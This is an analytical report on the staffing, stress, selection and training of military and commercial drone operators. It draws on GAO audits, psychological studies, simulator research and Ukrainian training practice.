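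The services have begun to create careers in unmanned systems. In 2024 the Navy established the robotics warfare specialist, an enlisted occupation for sailors who operate and maintain them. The Army has moved to combine its separate drone operator and drone repairer jobs. A combined job suits a small unit, which may have room for only one specialist, but that person cannot repair one drone while flying another.

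CNA, a research organisation that works closely with the Navy, reported in 2021 that six strategy documents on future naval forces paid too little attention to the manpower, personnel, training and education that working with autonomous systems would require. The framework for unmanned systems, for example, listed networks, control systems, infrastructure, interfaces, AI and data as things the vehicles would depend on, but left out people. A memorandum on a fleet of crewed and unmanned ships included an instruction for the office responsible for warfare systems to provide the force, but no similar instruction for the personnel office.

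This evidence covers only planning documents. Some of them mentioned recruitment and education in general terms, and personnel staff may have been working on the details elsewhere. The omission still matters because strategy documents influence budgets, and a service that funds vehicles years before it funds staff posts will probably have to assemble crews without much preparation.

Halldale Group's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*, published in September 2026, reports that the US Army has enough one-way attack drones to equip every squad but has not trained enough soldiers to fly them. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which started in 2025, had set a deadline for equipping the squads but depended on the Army to train the operators. Units had accepted 12,080 drones from the first round of purchases.

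Colonel Gregory Merkl, who runs the Army's part of the programme, wants soldiers to treat jamming as routine, like map reading. That takes practice and probably many drones. The share of squads with at least two people who can fly a drone under jamming would be a more useful measure than the number of drones delivered, which is easy to report. With two pilots, a squad can still use its drones if one pilot is injured or transferred.

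### Stress from the schedule

Crew surveys can reveal strain that staffing totals miss, but their results depend on who answers and what the researchers ask. GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Participants in 12 of the groups agreed that affecting front-line operations every day was a good part of the job. In a questionnaire afterwards, 19 of 41 sensor operators were dissatisfied with their total pay and benefits, compared with 13 of 64 pilots. GAO warned that these results do not represent the whole force, since they cover only the participants serving at those bases. The results also exclude anyone who had already left because of the job.

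Staff shortages and schedules feature strongly in the older surveys. In a 2011 study for the Air Force by Chappelle, Salinas and McDonald, drone operators mainly attributed their stress to low staffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours, and put less emphasis on combat. These are self-reports, and operators may find it easier to complain about schedules than about killing. But their answers fit the staffing records, since a unit with a fifth of its pilot posts empty must fly the same patrols with fewer people.

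Changing the shift pattern may not be enough to reduce fatigue. Tvaryanas and MacPherson surveyed Predator crews again in 2009, after their unit had adjusted its shifts for this purpose, and found little improvement. A shortage of time off could explain this, because rearranging shifts does not reduce the total hours worked.

The cause of boredom is harder to identify. The 2006 survey of Predator pilots found that the control station contributes, but the surveillance task also involves hours of watching an unchanging scene. Extra crew members would allow shorter spells at the screen, so staffing could ease the boredom the task produces.

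### Distress from the task

Drone crews may follow someone for days, take part in an attack, and then examine the result on screen, although they face no physical danger from the people they watch. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of stress symptoms among Israeli operators, notes that operators may see dead bodies several times during their service.

Estimates of how often this leads to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) vary with the method. Chappelle and colleagues reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 Air Force drone operators who answered a questionnaire had symptoms that met the diagnostic criteria. Medical records gave a rate of under 1 per cent. A questionnaire can overstate the rate because no clinician has checked the symptoms, while records can understate it because people may avoid a doctor who could stop them from flying.

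Non-response adds to the uncertainty, because distressed operators might be more willing than others to answer, or too exhausted to do so. Suppose that only half the people invited to such a survey answer, and 4.3 per cent of them have the symptoms. If the rate is twice as high among those who don't answer, the rate for everyone invited is about 6.5 per cent, but if it is half as high, the overall rate is about 3.2 per cent.

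In 2013 Otto and Webber used records to compare mental health diagnoses among 709 Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had higher rates, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and previous diagnoses. Both groups had the same reasons to avoid a diagnosis, so the comparison is more reliable than either group's rate alone.

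The newest review is *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, by Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Chinese military hospitals. It describes the rate of PTSD among drone operators as comparable to that of certain combat troops, and sometimes higher. But its main figure, from a study of US Army drone operators by Nelson and colleagues, is lower: 8.2 per cent developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with a typical 10 to 18 per cent among deployed combat troops. The review also cites research by Ortega in which no operator met the full criteria.

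The disagreement is partly about definitions. The standard American criteria for PTSD generally require exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and researchers disagree about whether watching a strike on a screen qualifies. Xue and colleagues therefore give more weight to moral injury, the guilt and shame that follow an act a person believes was wrong. An operator can suffer badly from moral injury without having PTSD, so a low rate of PTSD is weak evidence that crews are well.

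The review's most useful comparison is between crews who only watch and crews who also attack. Preliminary studies found more moral distress and burnout among the attacking crews, although rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. The studies measured burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a standard questionnaire on exhaustion and related symptoms. If both kinds of crew work similar shifts in similar control stations, the difference probably comes from the task. If attacking crews work longer hours or have fewer colleagues to relieve them, staffing could explain part of the difference.

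To separate the effects of working hours from those of carrying out strikes, researchers could survey strike crews and surveillance crews on the same rota, then survey them again after their hours change but their missions stay the same. The Air Force's combat-to-dwell policy is a less informative test, because a unit that leaves combat for a few months stops both the night shifts and the strikes.

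## Studies of selection and training

The Air Force could ease its shortage of drone pilots by raising pay, cutting patrols or recruiting people who had never flown. In September 2008 its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, announced a trial to find out whether such recruits could learn the job. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* lists what trainees had to master: talking to air traffic controllers, filing flight plans, flying visually and by instruments, the rules of war and several kinds of weapons. Little of this is steering, so a trainee with excellent hand control could still fail.

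### Pilots, non-pilots and video-game players

Aviation Today (2005) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory study that found that 150 to 200 hours of flight time was enough for most pilots to perform basic Predator manoeuvres and landings. The study is apparently *Impact of Prior Flight Experience on Learning Predator UAV Operator Skills* (Schreiber, Lyon and colleagues, 2002), in which people with different flying backgrounds learned to fly a Predator simulator. More experienced pilots did not do significantly better than less experienced ones on the basic tasks.

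The result suggests that a service gains little hand-flying skill by choosing a fighter pilot with 1,000 hours over a recent graduate with 200. It doesn't show that people with no flight hours would do equally well. Some experience may even hinder pilots, because those used to landing partly by feel and peripheral vision have to stop relying on both.

Accident records provide a rough measure of judgement, which basic manoeuvres hardly test. Aviation Today reported that in the Air Force's study of 221 mishaps, experienced military pilots made as many judgement errors as enlisted operators with no earlier flight training. But the two groups generally flew different aircraft on different missions, so this result does not show that their judgement was equally good.

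*Operator Selection for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (McKinley, McIntire and Funke, 2011) compared pilots, experienced video-game players and a control group. The 30 volunteers trained on eight tasks relevant to unmanned flight. The table gives the average results for two of these tasks.

| Group | Score for finding, identifying and tracking targets (higher is better) | Glide-slope error when landing (lower is better) |
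|---|---|---|
| Video-game players | 594 | 41.0 |
| Pilots | 563 | 30.5 |
| Control group | 568 | 57.1 |

Gamers did best with targets, by about 5 per cent. Both gamers and pilots landed better than the control group, and pilots were best at managing several different tasks at once. A service could reasonably conclude that gamers are promising sensor operators and that pilots have an advantage in the part of the job most like supervision. The study cannot show that gaming produced the gamers' skill, because people with quick visual perception may be more likely to take up games and keep playing them.

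In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) tested decisions instead of control. Sixty gamers, private pilots and professional pilots each made 21 decisions during a simulated cargo flight, at three levels of danger. Professional pilots and gamers were the most confident, but gamers were less overconfident overall, as Medical Xpress (2017) reports. Gamers' confidence also remained a fair guide to their accuracy as the danger rose, which is useful in a supervisor, who has to know when to ask for help.

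All three groups were more confident in decisions the aircraft controlled than in those where the operator intervened. That is sensible if the automation is more accurate, but it could make operators from any group slow to challenge its mistakes. Choosing gamers over pilots would not remove that risk, so a programme would have to address it through training or design.

### What a test score predicts

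Selection tests are meant to identify good trainees before the service pays to train them. *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome* (Carretta, 2013) examined 139 officers who entered the Air Force's basic drone pilot course, of whom 74.8 per cent passed. The pilot section of the Air Force's officer aptitude test had a correlation of 0.378 with passing. The Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM), a broader score that combines the aptitude test with a coordination test and credit for flying hours, had a correlation of 0.480.

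A correlation of 0 would mean that the score gave no information about who passed, and 1 would mean a perfect prediction. At 0.480, the PCSM score accounts for about 23 per cent (0.480 squared) of the variation in results. If this is an ordinary, uncorrected correlation, officers who passed had scored an average of 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who failed, a large difference. The correlation is also high for a test of this kind. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 samples, mostly from conventional pilot training, ALMamari and Traynor found an average correlation of 0.17 for the aptitude test's pilot section.

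A useful selection test can still reject many candidates who would have passed. Of the 139 officers, 104 passed and 35 failed. The course had no minimum PCSM score, and Carretta calculated that a minimum of 25 would have screened out 12 of those who failed and raised the pass rate to 80.2 per cent. With 23 failures remaining, that rate implies 93 passes, so the minimum would also have excluded 11 officers who passed.

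Whether a minimum score is worthwhile depends on the supply of applicants. With one, the school would need about 130 trainees to produce 104 graduates, instead of 139. This saves nine places if enough applicants score above the minimum, but a service short of such applicants would lose 11 pilots.

Success in the training course, the outcome Carretta used, is also a limited measure of a good operator. GAO describes the course as 39 hours of flying a small crewed aircraft, instrument training in a simulator, and classroom lessons on unmanned aircraft. A test that predicts success in this course may mostly predict who can learn to fly conventionally. Research on supervisors would need ratings or simulator results from people who already supervise vehicles.

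Air traffic controllers may be a closer match, since they monitor many aircraft without flying any. Burgoyne et al. (2025) tested attention control, the ability to keep to a task and ignore distractions. Among student controllers, it explained 9.1 per cent of the variation in academic performance that the military's standard qualification test did not explain. Among student naval aviators, it added little, and the result was not statistically significant. The samples were small, but the contrast is a reason for programmes recruiting supervisors to try such tests.

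### From a task list to a training need

A training-needs analysis compares the skill required for each task in the task analysis with the skill recruits already have. If practice can close the gap, the analyst chooses a training method and a test.

One person supervises ten survey drones flying at 60 metres over woodland, where the tallest trees reach 25 metres. Each autopilot uses an air-pressure sensor to hold its height. The sensor on one drone begins to drift, so the drone sinks by a metre a second while its reported height stays at 60 metres. It will reach the treetops in 35 seconds. The only sign of trouble is that a second height reading on the display, from satellite positioning, is falling. To leave time for the command to arrive and the drone to climb, the supervisor must act within 20 seconds.

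| Step | Required skill | Recruits' present skill | Training method | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the heights disagree | Within 10 seconds, 95% of the time | 60% of the time | Routine simulated flights with occasional hidden faults | Unannounced faults late in a long session |
| Work out which height is wrong | Within 5 seconds | Most trust the one that matches the plan | Lessons on how the autopilot uses its sensors, with varied examples | Faults that did not appear in the lessons |
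| Take over | Order a climb using satellite height, within 5 seconds | Most press "hold height" | Repeated drills | Speed and choice of command |
| Keep watch on the other nine | Notice another fault within 30 seconds | Most forget to look | Drills with two faults | A second fault during the first |

The gap in the third row is more revealing than the 35-percentage-point gap in the first. Pressing "hold height" seems right but makes no difference, because the autopilot is already holding the height that the faulty sensor reports. A supervisor who has learned only what each button does will quickly make this mistake, while one who understands where the autopilot gets its information can work out the right command, even for a fault that nobody has demonstrated.

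If supervisors still catch only 80 per cent of the faults after plenty of practice, more training is probably the wrong remedy. Software could compare the two heights continuously and raise an alarm when they differ by ten metres. Supervisors would then need less practice at noticing faults and could have more time to practise responding to them. The analyst should therefore finish while designers can still add the alarm.

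Catching a few faults in a test is weak evidence of a supervisor's competence. A supervisor who catches 80 per cent of faults has about an 11 per cent chance of catching ten out of ten (0.8 to the tenth power), while one who meets the 95 per cent standard has a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. A pass mark of ten out of ten would fail many competent people and still let some weak ones through. Including more faults would make the result more reliable, but candidates would also learn to expect them.

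The National Academies have published a field test that US state transport departments can use to certify drone pilots for increasingly complex missions. A proctor administers the test and evaluates the pilot's ability to operate the aircraft. Standard criteria like these would also help employers of fleet supervisors, although a test for supervisors would need to include long quiet periods and unexpected failures.

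### Simulators and transfer to real vehicles

A simulator can reproduce a drone pilot's workplace more completely than an airline pilot's, because a drone pilot already works in a room of screens and doesn't feel the aircraft move. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes a training system that the manufacturer L-3 Link delivered to Creech Air Force Base for Predator crews. The system used real control-station hardware and the aircraft's own flight software, and it simulated wind, weather, time of day and heat effects.

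Copying the equipment does not guarantee that the training transfers to real vehicles. One way to measure transfer is to compare students who use a simulator with students who don't:

transfer effectiveness = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed after using it) ÷ simulator hours

Suppose students need 20 flight hours to reach the required standard, but only 14 after ten hours in the simulator. The transfer effectiveness ratio is (20 − 14) ÷ 10 = 0.6, so each simulator hour replaces an average of 36 minutes of flying. The simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60 per cent as much as a flight hour. Later simulator hours usually replace less flying than earlier ones, so the ratio for ten hours does not show that 50 hours would be worth the cost.

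This measure works well for landing but poorly for rare emergencies, since an instructor can't safely stage most of them in a real aircraft. In simulator training for these emergencies, realistic faults probably matter more than realistic scenery. A simulator with a plain map and believable sensor errors might prepare supervisors well for the drifting height sensor. One with detailed terrain would prepare them badly if its autopilot always failed with a loud alarm.

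### Learning with the autopilot on

Trainees who will use automation could learn with it from the start, which would make early lessons easier. Blitch (2012), in *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, tested this with 20 students with no flying experience, who used the Air Force Research Laboratory's Predator simulator over four sessions of about an hour. They practised slowing down, turning and descending, with 20 one-minute attempts at each. During the turns, an autopilot handled the throttle and pitch for half the students. All the students then tried to land five times by hand.

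Students who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct glide slope, with an average error score of 186 compared with 124 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they followed the route over the ground. By the fifth landing, the glide-slope scores were 132 and 111, and the difference was no longer significant. Nobody met the simulator's standard for a successful landing.

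Blitch attributes the difference to the autopilot, and students could plausibly have learned less about throttle and pitch because they practiced them less. But the groups may have been unequal from the start. In the slowing-down exercise, before anyone had an autopilot, the students who would train entirely by hand met the standard in an average of 5.7 out of 20 attempts, compared with 1.3 for the others. They also made smaller height and speed errors. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with so few students they could still account for much of the later result.

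An earlier experiment by Clegg, Heggestad and Blalock, which Blitch tried to replicate, had similar results. Novices learned to run a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser. Automation helped them at first, but the advantage faded as they gained skill, and some did worse when the researchers removed the automation. Removing it gradually did not prevent this. Both experiments studied beginners who must eventually work by hand, so they are a weaker guide to jobs that never require manual work.

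### Skill fade

The meta-analysis *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) found that performance fell by an average of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. The decline was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

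These findings suggest that hand-flying practice would not fully prevent skill fade in operators of unmanned vehicles. The skills a remote supervisor loses fastest may be diagnosis and planning, which manual landings would hardly exercise. However, airline pilots had flown by hand for years before they relied on automation. Someone who learned to land a drone in a six-week course might lose that physical skill much faster.

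### Crews and handovers

Most studies of operator skill test people one at a time, although many operators work in crews. A Reaper pilot and sensor operator must agree on what they are looking at, divide the work when something fails, and correct each other without causing offence. Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues (2010), in *Training Interventions to Reduce Predator Crew Errors*, treated mishaps as a crew-training problem. They worked for a crew-training company, a research consultancy and the Air Force Research Laboratory, so some of them had a commercial interest in such training.

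Crew training should test what information reaches the other person. In the woodland example, one supervisor might hand the sinking drone to a colleague and say only that it has a height problem. The colleague could then press "hold height" without knowing that a sensor has failed. In a better handover, the supervisor says which sensor has failed, what the drone is doing and who now has control, and the colleague repeats it back. An instructor can plant an error in the first message and see whether the crew catches it.

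### Proficiency for supervising many aircraft

ASSURE's A26 project for the FAA aimed to determine what proficiency a person needs to supervise several aircraft. The team had planned an experiment with people but dropped it in September 2021 to do more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available. ASSURE's findings on training therefore come from a literature review, task analysis and expert opinion. In most of the experiments the team reviewed, participants had no drone pilot's certificate or flying experience, and none of the studies used real vehicles on the kinds of missions that companies intend to fly.

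For delivery drones, the team identified 38 kinds of unexpected event, such as a lost link or an emergency in the airspace. It also listed 78 possible causes of a bad decision. Of the 18 that involved automation, 14 concerned the supervisor's trust in it or understanding of it, and four were hardware or software faults. The team concluded that memorising facts beyond what the tasks require may matter less than learning to recognise and evaluate critical situations. That conclusion is sensible, but a count of possible causes does not show how often each occurs.

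Industry experts told the team that a supervisor might have only a high-school education and some training. They expected each drone to have about one unexpected event a week and to handle most of these events itself. If a supervisor watches 100 drones for 40 of the week's 168 hours, and events are spread evenly, about 24 events will occur during those hours (100 × 40 ÷ 168). If the drones handle 95 per cent of them, the supervisor handles about 1.2 a week. With 38 equally common kinds of event, the supervisor would handle each kind about once every 32 weeks, too seldom for experience to replace practice.

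A specialist who covers a larger region could handle unexpected events instead. A specialist serving ten supervisors would see each kind of event about every three weeks. The supervisors would need to learn only how to recognise trouble and hand it over, so their course could be much shorter. The team also proposed a "watch supervisor", who would look out for distracted colleagues. Both roles would add posts, offsetting some of the staff savings from giving each person more drones.

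The project could not determine which aptitudes matter most, alone or in combination, and found no validated measure of multitasking with several aircraft. Wing's delivery pilots in the later experiment already had years of experience, so the results cannot show how much training newcomers, including the flight coordinators proposed under Part 108, would need.

### Training that units did not complete

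Initial courses vary greatly in length. These figures come from GAO's 2015 audit of US military training.

| Operators | Initial training |
|---|---|
| Drones of up to 20 pounds, usually an additional duty | About 2 weeks |
| Army operators of the Shadow, Hunter and Gray Eagle | 20 to 33 weeks |
| Air Force drone specialists | About 9 months |
| Navy pilots of the Fire Scout helicopter | 7 to 8 weeks, after training on crewed helicopters |

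The Army gave its enlisted operators no training on crewed aircraft, even for the Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator. This shows that people can do such a job without learning to fly conventionally, but the two services' aircraft, missions and automation differed too much to tell whether they do it as well as Air Force pilots.

Operators are also supposed to continue training in their units, but GAO found serious shortfalls. The Army reviewed its Shadow units after its chief of staff asked whether poor training was contributing to mishaps in combat. Of 65 units that were not deployed, 61 were at the lowest levels of training proficiency in fiscal year 2014. They flew an average of 150 training hours each, while even the middle level required 340. One pilot told GAO of completing 36 training hours in three years, half the required number.

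Pilots in all eight Army focus groups said that other duties, such as mowing lawns, cleaning and standing guard, took up much of their time. Many Shadow units belonged to infantry brigades whose commanders did not fully understand what drone crews needed to practise. The Army's readiness reports combined drone crews with other troops, so headquarters sometimes chose a unit for deployment and discovered only later that many of its pilots had not finished training.

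All 13 deployed Shadow units were at the two highest levels. However, the Army based these ratings on hours flown, which deployed units build up on their missions. A crew could fly 440 hours of routine surveillance without a sensor failing, so the ratings reflect opportunity to fly more than skill.

In seven Air Force units at Creech, an average of 35 per cent of pilots had completed training for all their required missions. Pilots blamed staff shortages. The seven units do not represent the whole Air Force, but low completion rates are to be expected when combat patrols take priority over practice.

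The Army has since corrected some of these problems. According to GAO, it exempted 31 per cent of students on its instructor course from at least one entry requirement in 2015, but only about 4 per cent by 2022. It also began discussing drone units' flying hours at monthly readiness meetings. But in March 2025 the defence department rejected a recommendation it had originally accepted, to set out how the services should coordinate drone pilot training. It argued that each service is legally responsible for its own training and that drones had become too varied for a single strategy. GAO replied that the department could issue several strategies.

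The Army also has a newer course for soldiers who specialise in small drones. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reported in August that about 30 soldiers were training in Arizona as tactical unmanned aircraft system specialists. The Army already has more attack drones than trained operators, so the number of graduates matters as much as the course content.

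### Ukraine's short courses

Ukrainian schools commonly train drone pilots in about two to six weeks. Many graduates fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that the pilot steers by hand while watching the video feed through goggles. Students usually begin on a computer simulator, where a crash doesn't damage a drone, and then fly real drones around obstacles and at targets. Manufacturers also teach units to use their products, and the units report problems back to them. These reports can lead to changes in later batches and lessons.

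Instructors describe dealing with jamming as a major part of the job. Pilots must learn to place antennas, plan routes around jammers, change frequencies and keep flying when the video breaks up. The link may also fail in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Some drones avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which their pilots must learn not to snag.

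With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. Pilots then need less training in steering through interference, and more of the course can cover choosing the right target, locking on at a suitable distance and noticing when the software has locked on to something else. They have to make these judgements before the link fails, because they can't correct a bad lock afterwards.

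Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. These figures come from wartime experience rather than a controlled trial, and pilots may use guided drones against different targets from unguided ones. The figures also don't measure how much training the guidance saves. A school could measure this by testing students after one, two and four weeks, with and without guidance, under the same jamming.

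Public evidence about these courses comes mostly from instructors and manufacturers. They know well what pilots struggle with, but they have little contact with students who would have succeeded with less teaching, and manufacturers have a reason to call their products easy to fly. Course length understates total training because new pilots keep learning from experienced crews at the front. A unit that expects to lose most of its drones can also accept mistakes that would be unacceptable over a city.

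### Whether automation shortens training

ASSURE's literature review predicted that more automated systems would need fewer weeks or months of training because operators would have less to do by hand. The simulator finding on flying experience and the Army's use of enlisted operators give this view some support, since they suggest that a service can drop much of a conventional pilot's education. Neither measures how training time changes when the same vehicle becomes more automated.

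Bainbridge makes the opposing argument that operators may need more training the less often they have to intervene. The airline pilots' trouble with diagnosis and the wider research on skill fade support this reasoning, but they do not show that the extra training outweighs the savings. The Reaper course grew from 49 to 83 days, but this cannot settle the question unless the Air Force separates the time spent on automation from the time spent on new weapons and missions.

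Both arguments can be right about different parts of a career. Suppose automation cuts an initial course from 12 weeks to six, which saves 30 working days, but operators then need two extra days of failure practice every three months. The extra practice cancels the saving after three years and nine months, so automation reduces total training only for operators who leave before then.

The change would also move training from schools to operational units. Schools would see an initial saving in their budgets, but units would have to fit practice in handling failures around patrols, guard duty and lawn mowing.
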